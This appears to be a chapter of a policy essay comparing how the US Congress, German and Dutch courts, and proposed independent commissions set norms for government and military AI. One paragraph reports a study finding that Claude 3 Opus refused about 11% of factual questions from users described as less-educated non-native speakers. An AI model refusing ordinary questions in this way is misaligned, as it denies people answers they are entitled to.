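The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9. The bill's AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted this language from Democrats, perhaps because it promotes military AI as well as restricting it. As Coons and Reed introduced it, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight.

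Most of the safeguards are in section 1647 of the committee's bill. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", meaning they can supervise the system, intervene or stop it, ensure it complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates. The Pentagon must sort systems into two tiers by risk, test them in realistic conditions, record their failures, and train people to question and override the systems' recommendations. Section 1653 requires the secretary to write regulations that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

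The committee also adopted Slotkin's three prohibitions and removed her waiver. Removing the waiver makes the ban on autonomous killing look stricter than it is. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the ban as forbidding lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's weapons directive uses the same phrase without clearly defining it, and the department would still decide which level suits each kind of system. A secretary with that power would have little need of a waiver, though the statute would still prevent a secretary from abolishing human supervision altogether.

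The surveillance ban would probably change more. It would forbid the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. This seems to cover the analyst's list drawn from purchased phone locations, so a contract for "any lawful use" would not permit that list, regardless of the vendor's views. But the Arms Control Association considers these protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills, and the committee left out Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons.

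The House bill delegates more. Section 1524 requires the Pentagon to update its weapons directive to cover AI that supports or influences decisions about force. The text before the House committee, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, included operational planning and the development of targets. The new policy must cover human responsibility, audits, testing, training and human intervention, but the House mostly left the Pentagon to decide the rules on each. Section 1502 creates a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1089 requires a doctrine for unmanned systems, with the sole condition that it comply with "safety and legal requirements".

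Disputes over other subjects then held up both bills. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House had already voted down the terms for debating its own version. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached a disputed voter ID measure. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, they still had only the committee's text of the Senate bill.

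There was no final text on December 3, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward a package that could combine the defense act with a farm bill and a stopgap to fund the government beyond December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) quotes him as saying that the defense act "has come together" and needs a bill to carry it. He thought the text might appear that weekend. If the package fails and nothing else passes before the new Congress meets on January 3, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, in a House that Democrats will control.

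### Which choices belong in the statute

A detailed statute has a better democratic mandate than an executive order. Voters can find out how their senator voted on AI tracking, and the opposition takes part in writing the law. A statute is also more durable, because neither a president nor a secretary can revoke or edit it.

Statutes are hard to change, which is a drawback when the rule is wrong. A statute that regulated only weapons that fire by themselves would not cover a chatbot that proposes targets to a human officer, and fixing it would take another vote in both chambers. No list of forbidden uses can cover every future case. Officials using test results can revise a regulation much faster, but delegation also lets them make choices that need no technical knowledge. For example, they could decide how many people a targeting system may wrongly identify as soldiers, a moral question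 that engineers have no special authority to answer.

A reasonable division would have Congress decide which uses to forbid, who answers for mistakes and how large a risk to civilians is acceptable, while the department decides how to measure that risk. Slotkin's error standard comes close to this division, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not, because the department would decide both what level is appropriate and whether it had met that level.

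American constitutional law doesn't force Congress to choose well. The Supreme Court allows a delegation if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the official, and it has struck down laws for lacking one only in 1935. In 2025 it upheld a broad delegation to the telecommunications regulator. It is even more permissive about the military. In *Loving v. United States* (1996), it let the president decide which factors can justify a death sentence in military courts, partly because the president already commands the armed forces. (Germany's constitutional court requires the legislature to decide much more itself.)

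Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves. For the previous forty years, under *Chevron* deference, they had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. Suppose Congress barred benefits offices from letting AI use "proxies for ethnicity" to list likely fraudsters. Before 2024, a federal agency could have decided that postcodes were not proxies, and a court would probably have deferred if that reading was reasonable. Now the court would decide, so judges also help write the norm when a statute is unclear.

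Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court named "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that do so. The Senate's phrase about human judgment uses one of those words, so the secretary would have wide discretion. Few disputes would reach a judge. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from its public comment requirements, and it doesn't let courts review military authority exercised in the field in wartime. A vague statute on military AI could therefore leave the Pentagon with fewer outside checks than GSA faced over its purchasing clause.

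### Permission for each deployment

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a middle course in which Congress bans AI in the most easily abused parts of government, then lifts the ban for one system at a time. He thinks Congress can't foresee all the design choices that matter, but that it would be unwise to trust the executive to make them alone.

His example is an AI that helps decide whom to prosecute. It searches data the government has lawfully collected or bought, such as intelligence, camera footage and mortgage applications, for possible crimes, then obtains warrants for more information and recommends cases. The system might find thousands of real crimes, but officials could also use it only against their opponents. Those opponents might struggle to defend themselves even if everyone else had done the same thing, because defendants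 rarely succeed by arguing that prosecutors singled them out. This danger exists without AI. In 2025 a federal housing official referred several of Trump's adversaries to the Justice Department over their mortgage applications, including Schiff, who denied wrongdoing. An AI could search everyone's application for such cases.

Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress would first list the protected uses, perhaps criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would approve development in advance, so the Justice Department could build and test a prototype. To use the system on real suspects, the department would have to apply to Congress. In its application, it would describe the models and safeguards, report the test results, and specify who may use the system, for what, and which changes the department could make later without asking Congress again.

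Congress would then negotiate conditions. For this system, it might require that the software examine files in random order without seeing names or political donations, that staff from both parties can read the search logs, and that permission expires after two years. If both chambers passed a bill and the president signed it, the department could use the system. Officials who willfully used it without such a law, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

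This procedure lets Congress judge qualities that it can't define in a statute. O'Keefe compares it to a confirmation hearing, where senators judge a nominee's character from past conduct. A committee could ask to see what the system does when an official tells it to find damaging information about a critic of the president. He thinks the comparison fits because soldiers and civil servants restrain presidents partly because they can refuse orders. If obedient software did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

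Requiring a law for each approval also avoids a weakness in the Coons-Reed exemption, which applies if Congress is told about a weapon and does not object. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president. An objection would therefore probably need to be a new law, which the president could veto. Under O'Keefe's plan, the system stays off unless Congress passes a law approving it.

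The plan works less well for fast-changing models. O'Keefe would let an approval cover maintenance and security fixes, but a vendor may retire the underlying model within a year or two. Congress would then have to pass another law, unless it had approved replacements in advance, which would hand much of the choice back to the department. He would also exempt "narrow" AI systems because they are unlikely to displace many civil servants, but a program that ranks suspects by postcode could be narrow and still send investigators to the wrong people.

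The plan would not cover most public services. The benefits office could run its assistant without asking Congress, though it might need permission for its fraud list if criminal investigators used it.

### Government AI that follows the law

O'Keefe had earlier argued that developers should build government AI to follow the law. Such a system would refuse an illegal instruction, as a conscientious official should. The legislature would become the author of many behavior norms at once, because statutes about privacy, discrimination and evidence would bind the model without Congress having to rewrite them for AI. If the head of the benefits office told the assistant to hide an exemption that the law required it to disclose, the assistant would have to disclose it anyway.

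O'Keefe himself says this is not enough. The law will always have gaps, capable AI systems will be good at finding them, and using a loophole is legal by definition. A law-following model could still make the analyst's list if buying and searching the location data were both lawful. The prosecution system might pass the legal checks on each file while an official chose whose files it received. Singling people out for their politics is unconstitutional, but a model that examines one mortgage application at a time can't detect the pattern.

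Someone must also tell the model what the law means. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees. If the government applied the same rule to its AI, the model would follow the president's reading of the law even when an independent reading is most needed. Congress could require the model to follow court rulings over the attorney general's opinions, but many surveillance questions never reach a court.

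### Gridlock and expertise

All these plans depend on Congress, which is the obvious objection to them. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but thinks that automating the executive branch without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous. He also points out that early Congresses decided military matters down to the number of troops and their daily rations. This precedent is only mildly reassuring, because the training of a language model is harder to understand than rations are.

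His default ban is a better answer, because it changes who suffers from deadlock. At present, if Congress can't agree, the executive can mostly deploy what it likes. Under the ban, the president would have to persuade Congress before deploying a system. But Congress would first have to enact the ban, probably over the objections of a president who would lose power by it. Deadlock could then also block useful systems, including ones that find fraud or trafficking more fairly than investigators do now.

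Disputes over other issues can also cause gridlock. The parties on the Senate committee agreed on AI, but the defense bill stalled over Iran. Attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress feels it must pass is probably the best way to get them enacted, but it weakens the process. The full committee and six of its seven subcommittees considered their drafts in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service, and members may get only days to read the final package. GSA's process had more throughput legitimacy because it included two rounds of public comment.

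Lack of expertise is easier to remedy. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and O'Keefe wants a successor for AI with experts for the majority, experts for the minority and some shared nonpartisan staff. Some of them would have security clearances, so they could examine classified systems without relying on the executive's account. Such an office would help with detailed statutes as much as with individual approvals. The Senate bill relies instead on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Requiring realistic tests by law will achieve little if that office has too few people to run them.

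The people whom military AI puts at greatest risk are mostly civilians in other countries, who have no vote, and more expertise would not change that. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before a system goes into use. The committee wrote a flat ban on AI tracking of people in the United States, but to protect civilians under an air campaign it relied mainly on testing, training and whatever level of human judgment the Pentagon considers appropriate.

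## Court rulings in Germany and the Netherlands: rights and the protection of minorities

German parliaments have much less freedom than Congress to leave such choices to officials. On February 16, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court overturned parts of Hesse's and Hamburg's laws on police data analysis because the two state parliaments had set almost no limits on it. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch system for finding welfare fraud. Both cases concerned the kind of norms that the benefits office needs for its list of likely fraudsters, though neither involved a chatbot.

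### The police platform in Hesse

Hesse bought the analysis platform Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA, but the state parliament passed a law for it only in 2018. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023), the platform drew on three police databases, phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. A person could be in the data merely as a witness or a victim.

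Hesse's interior ministry told the court that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these they were averting a danger, and in the other 12,000 they were trying to prevent serious crimes at an earlier stage, under a separate part of the law. The state argued that police miss warnings when information is scattered across databases, as they had during a series of murders across Germany by the neo-Nazi group NSU. Hamburg largely copied the law in 2019 but had never used it.

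The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide, in principle, how others use her personal data. The court had derived this right from the constitution in 1983, in a case about a national census. It now held that automated analysis interferes with the right again, after the original collection, because combining records can reveal things about a person that no single record shows.

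The judges accepted the purpose of the laws and agreed that ordinary searches could not achieve it as well. But they ruled that the more data an analysis covers and the more powerful its methods, the stronger the grounds for it must be. For the most intrusive analysis, the police need an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty. Specific facts must point to a type of incident, a foreseeable time and particular people. The two laws allowed analysis to prevent any offense on a long list, without requiring such facts.

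Germany's Federal Constitutional Court judges a law on automated data analysis by what it permits, according to the court's own summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The Hesse and Hamburg laws permitted self-learning systems and machine predictions of who is dangerous, and it didn't matter that software for unlimited analysis did not exist yet. Hesse replied that its police always started from a crime that someone had committed or was suspected of committing. The court rejected this defense because even that practice did not aim at an identifiable danger. Judging a law by what it permits is useful for AI, since a law that is harmless with this year's model may be harmful with next year's.

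### What parliament must decide itself

Much of the judgment concerns who should write the limits. It applies the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*), which the court developed in the 1970s. Under this doctrine, parliament itself must decide essential matters, mostly those essential to people's fundamental rights, and may not leave them to ministers or the police. One reason is that parliament debates in public with the opposition present, while a ministry can write an instruction in private.

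The doctrine lets parliament delegate technical judgments. In a 1978 case about the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the court held that only parliament could decide whether Germany should have nuclear power. But it also held that parliament could require reactors to match "the state of science and technology" and let officials work out what that meant, because a fixed technical rule would soon have protected people less well.

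The 2023 judgment makes a similar division for police who want to analyze data before there is an identifiable danger.

| Subject | What the statute must settle | What the administration may work out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which databases may feed the platform, and how far automatically, or a duty to set criteria in published regulations | Technical details |
| Methods | Basic limits on automation and on open-ended searches | Detailed design of the analysis |
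| Self-learning systems | An explicit ban | Nothing |
| Access | Only particular, qualified officers, for purposes named in the statute | Technical details of access controls |
| Data from bugged homes and remotely searched devices | A ban on using it at this early stage | How to label the data and keep it separate |

The administration must write down whatever it works out as general rules, and document and publish them in a form that parliament chooses. The court considered publication especially important here because few cases reach a judge. Vague police powers normally get clearer over time as people sue and judges interpret them, but people seldom find out that their records have gone through an analysis platform. Published criteria at least give data protection officers something to check.

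The benefits office would have to tell applicants far more under these rules than under the American purchasing memo, which requires vendors to disclose information to the agency but not to the public. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would probably also fail in a German police statute, unless parliament specified what the officer must decide. The doctrine's weakness is that nobody can say exactly what is essential until the court rules, so the court sets the limits of its own power.

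Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also wrote part of the norm for police software. It voided Hamburg's provision at once but let Hesse keep using its own for another seven and a half months, until September 30, 2023, under detailed conditions drafted by the eight judges. The police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious offense and that similar ones threatening life or the state would follow. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone taps, undercover agents and similarly intrusive sources.

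### More laws since the ruling

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle 2026) reports that the judgment set off a wave of state and federal legislation. The complainants are unlikely to have wanted this. The court had rejected the two laws but not the tool, as it had in nearly three dozen earlier cases on what the security services may do with information, so legislators could read the judgment as instructions for a safer statute. *Herrmann* (Euro Security 2023) reports that Bavaria's interior minister promised such a statute on the day of the ruling.

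Hesse also revised its law, lifting restrictions on AI in December 2024. This does not necessarily defy the court, which would allow self-learning systems with special safeguards where there is an identifiable danger. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that opposes the platform, nonetheless told the court that the new law barely limits anything. In the club's submission, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) point out that the law names the kinds of data but sets no limits on their volume, and excludes only data from bugged homes and remote searches. It allows more complex methods for weightier reasons but does not specify which methods. Palantir's configuration, training and updates then determine how deeply the software intrudes, so the company writes much of the norm.

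Kurz and colleagues also cite journalists who found that the police still process the same data as before the ruling and only hide some results from officers. They put current use at about 15,000 times a year, no less than before. A recent change to another Hessian law also requires psychiatric hospitals to tell the police about certain patients before releasing them, and this information can enter the platform. People with mental illness are few and widely feared, and hardly any politician would lose an election over such a rule.

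Other parliaments have been no more careful. The topic page *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* on the news site netzpolitik.org lists new police laws in several states, including Saxony. In Saxony-Anhalt, the interior committee passed its bill unchanged after experts warned that it ignored the court's requirements. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the options the court explained, above all the choice of which data to include.

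The federal government wants similar powers. One of its 2026 bills, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would add automated analysis across separate criminal proceedings to the code of criminal procedure. At a hearing on September 21, experts' views on three such bills ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) objects that the plans for the federal police leave open how to prevent discrimination, who supervises the software and how people can challenge it.

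Members of parliament may not know enough to write better limits. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, argues that ministers can answer to parliament only if both sides understand the software, and that political responsibility is otherwise only a formality. The essential-matters doctrine can force parliament to vote on a rule without ensuring that its members understand it.

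The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which had helped bring the original case against Hesse, challenged Bavaria's new law in July 2025. Its complaint, GFF (2025), relies on the essential-matters doctrine. In Berlin, the Greens and the Left challenged the new police law in the state's constitutional court after losing the vote on it. Opposition parties can bring this kind of challenge before the law has harmed anyone.

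### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

Dutch courts have less power to overturn laws than German courts. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to strike down an act of parliament as unconstitutional, but they may refuse to apply a law that conflicts with a treaty. The case against SyRI (System Risk Indication) therefore depended on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

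SyRI combined records from several public bodies and reported people who seemed likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. The government introduced it in 2014 and used it mainly in low-income neighborhoods, according to *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (Jacobson, 2020). Parliament passed the law without opposition, although the data protection authority had criticized the plan.

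On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court held that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). Fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state would not reveal the risk model, even to the judges, so they could not check whether it was accurate or treated poor or immigrant neighborhoods unfairly. Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* explains that the risk of discrimination was substantial because the state used SyRI in so-called problem neighborhoods.

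The Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020) lists the claimants as civil-liberties groups, a national council of benefit clients and two individuals. They did not have to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly reported, which mattered because people were not automatically told that SyRI had reported them.

The childcare benefits scandal was much worse, and Dutch courts did not stop it for years. The tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and recovers any overpayment. Under its all-or-nothing approach, a parent who couldn't document some small part of her own contribution might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. By early estimates, about 26,000 parents were affected. Some lost their homes or custody of their children.

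From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as a factor, so that, other things being equal, a non-citizen got a higher score. The officials did not know why the model had selected a file, so they had no way to notice when nationality was the reason.

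In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of 232 families, and journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and that the tax authority had still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people in 2018. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry reported "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

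| Case | What parliament did | What courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Police analysis in Hesse | Passed a law with few limits in 2018, a year after the purchase | Overturned its broadest part in 2023 |
| SyRI | Passed the law unopposed | Struck it down in 2020, six years after its introduction |
| Childcare benefits | Wrote strict repayment rules in 2005; its inquiry condemned the results in 2020 | Upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019 |

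The inquiry blamed parliament for writing a law that made no allowance for hardship, and the administrative courts for upholding the tax authority's harsh reading of it. The highest of these courts later apologized. A regulator with the power to inspect the tax authority's systems established that the model used nationality, which neither parliament nor the courts had done. By then the model had been in use for seven years.

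### Why a court should have any say

A majority can write norms whose burdens fall almost entirely on other people. SyRI would never have produced a report on most Dutch voters, and many of them probably liked the idea of catching cheats.

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely gave the best-known democratic argument for letting judges step in. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he conceded that judges have no special claim to choose a society's values. But he thought they could correct failures in the political process, such as when those in power block the channels of change, or when a majority repeatedly disadvantages a minority out of hostility or an inability to see shared interests. In his view, such intervention improves representation rather than replacing it.

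Using nationality in a risk score is close to Ely's clearest example. Non-citizens can't vote in national elections, so politicians have little reason to notice when a rule treats them worse. In Ely's view, a court should be suspicious of any such rule and ask the state to justify it. SyRI fits this argument less well, because most people in the targeted neighborhoods could vote. But they didn't know they were in the system, so they couldn't organize against it.

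Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, opposes letting judges strike down statutes. His essay *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) assumes a society with a working democracy, in which most people take rights seriously and disagree in good faith about what they require. Judges also disagree about rights, and they settle their disagreements by voting. Waldron sees no reason why the votes of a few judges should count for more than those of elected representatives, who are at least accountable to the citizens whose rights are in question. Legislators can also argue directly about what is fair, whereas judges tend to argue about texts and precedents.

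He adds that the people who lose a vote are often not the people whose rights are at stake. A member of parliament who voted against a police law may never appear in a police database, while a witness listed there may have supported the law. We therefore can't determine whether the majority has oppressed anyone by counting a law's opponents.

The childcare scandal gives Waldron some support, because judges were slow to see an injustice that ombudsman staff, journalists and politicians had already noticed. But it doesn't quite test his argument, which concerns courts that overrule statutes. These courts were reviewing officials' decisions, which Waldron accepts as their job, and they did it badly. The more general lesson is that judges are no more likely than anyone else to notice harm to a minority, particularly when each parent's case comes before them separately and looks like a dispute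 about receipts.

SyRI counts against Waldron's argument, which is strongest when a parliament has debated a right and reached a considered view. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI law without opposition, despite a regulator's warning, and had no such debate. Waldron accepts that his argument may not hold where prejudice against a minority is widespread, so he and Ely disagree partly about how often legislatures fail in this way. Judging by the record in Germany and the Netherlands, legislatures fail fairly often when they make laws about software.

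The German court's approach answers much of Waldron's objection. It told legislators that they could allow broad analysis with a strict threshold or narrow analysis with a lower one, and left the choice to them. The court sets a minimum standard, and parliament still writes any rules that go beyond it. But a reluctant parliament can do only the minimum, wait several years for the next complaint, and then revise the law again.

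Courts also can't choose which questions are brought to them. In the Hesse case, the judges reviewed only the threshold for starting an analysis, because the complainants had not argued their other points well enough. The court expressly left open whether the law's procedural safeguards were adequate for AI. The police could continue the roughly 2,000 analyses a year under the other half of the law. A commission or a parliament could have taken up both questions on its own initiative.

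### When there is no decision to appeal

All of these cases ended in a police search, a fraud report or a demand for repayment, which a court could recognize as state action against a person. An assistant can treat a minority worse without any of these happening. Suppose the woman asking about her brother writes in a regional dialect or imperfect German. The assistant may misunderstand her, talk down to her or send her to a website. If she gives up, the office never makes a decision about her.

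Researchers have measured all three kinds of harm in general-purpose models. Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2024) wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten varieties of English and had native speakers rate the replies. For varieties other than standard American and British English, the replies were rated 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) gave models the same factual questions with different descriptions of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of the questions when the user was described as a less educated, non-native speaker of English, and 3.6% when there was no description.

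In Germany, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025) compared seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Newer models may do better on some of these measures, but an office can't assume so, because vendors' published tests of political bias don't measure how a model answers someone writing in Bavarian.

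There is less evidence from services closer to government. Before the 2024 US election, the news organizations Proof News and Factchequeado tested chatbots on voting questions and found errors in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. A Spanish-speaking voter who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer would have had no official ruling to contest.

The German migration office, by contrast, has used software since 2017 that estimates an asylum seeker's origin from a recording of her speech. According to official answers to parliament, its error rate for Arabic dialects was roughly 15% to 20% in its early years. That is high for something so important, but the result goes into a file that leads to a formal decision, and a lawyer can request the recording and challenge the decision in court.

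Procedural law widens the gap. Dutch administrative courts hear appeals against a *besluit*, a written decision with legal effect, and a cold answer from a chatbot isn't one. The essential-matters doctrine is little help either, because it requires more of parliament as the interference with rights becomes more serious, and a single condescending reply interferes with them very little. The harm becomes serious only when thousands of people receive such replies, none of whom can see what the assistant told the others.

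A group could sue in a civil court on behalf of everyone affected, as was done successfully against SyRI, and use statistics as evidence. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted figures showing that schools sent Roma children to special schools far more often than other children, and held that the state had to justify the difference. To bring such a case about an assistant, the group would need to send it the same questions repeatedly in several dialects or get the office's own test results. A vendor's terms or the office's secrecy could prevent either.

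Language coverage is easier to litigate where parliament has already created a right. People in the province of Friesland may use Frisian with public bodies there, so a Frisian speaker has a statute to cite if the assistant answers only in Dutch. A Turkish speaker in Rotterdam has no comparable right, and a judge is unlikely to create one and then decide how good the Turkish answers must be. Somebody would have to write that standard, update it with each new model and pay for the tests. A court could order the office to stop using an assistant that fails Turkish speakers, but they would then have only the telephone line, which is in Dutch.

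## A proposed independent commission: insulation from elected politicians

A standing commission could set standards like the one for Turkish answers. In July 2026, Frazier and Reddie proposed a Commission on Public AI Use that could do some of this work. Congress would create it inside CAISI, the government's AI testing center, and make its members hard to dismiss so that a new administration couldn't reshape its work.

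The commission would measure models rather than write norms for them. It would have a committee for each field, such as the courts or law enforcement. The law-enforcement committee might include former prosecutors, defense attorneys, civil rights lawyers, police officials and community members. Each committee would write hypothetical cases and keep them sealed until the tests so that developers couldn't train for them. It would also gather the facts and the competing arguments. Panels of citizens drawn by lot would then decide the cases, and the committee would score each model on how closely its conclusions and reasons matched the panels'.

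Agencies would receive the scores but would not have to act on them. An official could still buy a low-scoring model if the law or the technical facts justified its answers. Frazier and Reddie compare the commission to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work and recommends improvements but doesn't run any of them.

However, Frazier and Reddie also want the model closest to the public's reasoning to get "a significant preference" in purchasing. A company that wants federal business would then train its models to score well, and the scores would start to work like norms. The committees would help author those norms, because they choose the cases and the facts. A benefits committee writing a case about the applicant whose brother sleeps on her sofa could tell the panel how much the office loses to fraud, or how many people never receive money they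 are owed, and the panel's answer might well depend on which fact it was given. Frazier and Reddie accept that in specialized fields a score is only as good as the committee's account of the facts.

A commission with binding powers could forbid the office to use an assistant that tells applicants to report such income just to be safe, even if the elected officials above the office disagreed. That would give the applicant a firmer rule, but it would also make the commission a much more attractive target for capture, and voters could not directly remove its members.

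To prevent capture, Frazier and Reddie borrow three protections from the US Sentencing Commission. No party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats, members serve staggered six-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause.

### The Sentencing Commission's record

Congress created the Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges on how severely to punish each crime. Few government norms involve more moral judgment. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, the president appoints seven voting members with the Senate's consent. At least three must be federal judges, and before choosing them he must consider six names from the judges' national body.

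John Mistretta, a defendant in a cocaine case, argued that Congress had given the U.S. Sentencing Commission too much of its lawmaking power. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the challengers also objected that the president's power to appoint judges to the commission and remove them from it would give the president undue influence over them. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the commission by 8 votes to 1, reasoning that Congress had given it significant direction and that judges know sentencing especially well. Justice Antonin Scalia, who called the commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress", dissented because he thought the sentencing guidelines were full of value judgments that belonged to legislators.

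The guidelines were binding at first. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines conflicted with the right to a jury trial, because judges were using them to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made them "effectively advisory". Judges must still calculate the recommended range, consider it and give reasons for their sentence, so the guidelines remain the starting point in every federal case.

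The sentencing guidelines show that a norm can have a lot of influence without binding anyone, which is encouraging for an advisory AI commission. But that influence depends on judges' duty to consult the guidelines. Congress could impose a similar duty on agencies, so that a benefits office that bought a low-scoring model would have to publish its reasons.

The protections against capture have a mixed record. In 1995 the U.S. Sentencing Commission voted 4–3 to drop guidelines that punished one gram of crack cocaine as severely as 100 grams of powder. Most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. Congress and President Clinton blocked the change by law, and the ratio stayed at 100 to 1 until 2010. The commissioners had secure jobs and sided with the minority, but elected politicians could still overrule them.

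Congress has also changed who may sit on the commission. In 2003 it replaced the requirement for "at least three" judges with a limit of "not more than 3", which would have allowed a president to appoint none. It restored the old wording in 2008.

Empty seats did more damage than either change. Alder (2022), in *US Sentencing Commission Restocked After Senate Confirmations*, reports that the commission lacked a quorum from 2019 until August 2022, so it couldn't update its guidance for judges after the First Step Act, a major sentencing law of December 2018. The Senate then confirmed all seven of President Biden's nominees in one evening, which staggered terms are supposed to prevent. Even when terms run on schedule, a president fills four or five of the seven seats in four years. The limit on members from one party therefore does more to prevent capture than the length of the terms.

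A commission with members from both parties can still agree. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Salaries and Expenses*, its five voting members in fiscal 2025 approved that year's amendments unanimously. But the law requires four votes, so any two of them could have blocked a change. The commission's June 2026 *Federal Register Notice of Proposed 2026-2027 Priorities* explained that three members might have voted to apply an inflation adjustment to people already in prison, one too few, so the commission didn't hold a hearing on it. If an AI commission stalled for three years, agencies would replace most of the models it had tested before it could act again.

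### German public broadcasting

Germany's public broadcasters are a closer comparison for a chatbot that answers voters, because Germany has long tried to keep politicians out of this publicly funded source of information. Each broadcaster has supervisory councils. At ZDF, a national television channel, the television council sets program guidelines and elects the director general, while a smaller administrative council oversees the budget and must approve the most senior appointments.

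In 2009 ZDF's director general wanted to renew the contract of its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, which required three-fifths of the fourteen votes on the administrative council. Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse and a council member, led the opposition to the renewal. The vote was seven to seven, so Brender had to leave. Every journalist at ZDF could see that politicians had removed their editor, even though nobody had censored a program.

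Two state governments took ZDF's founding treaty to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on March 25, 2014 that the treaty violated the freedom of broadcasting. Politicians and others close to the state held about 44% of the seats on both councils, and the court limited them to one third. It counted party representatives as close to the state, since they also compete for public office. It barred the executive from decisively influencing who filled the other seats, and required that members be free from instructions and protected from dismissal without an important reason.

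A bloc with 44% of the votes can stop any decision that needs a three-fifths majority, as happened to Brender, but a bloc with one third cannot. Since the reform, 20 of the television council's 60 members have come from federal, state and local government. The others come from groups such as churches, unions, employers and sports clubs, with seats for Muslims and for gay and transgender people.

The limit did not remove party politics. Members still met before votes in two informal groups, one close to the Christian Democrats and one close to the Social Democrats. Justice Andreas Paulus, who dissented in part, had wanted the councils to be almost entirely free of state representatives. Still, the limit is an improvement, because a governing party now needs the support of people who don't owe their seats to it.

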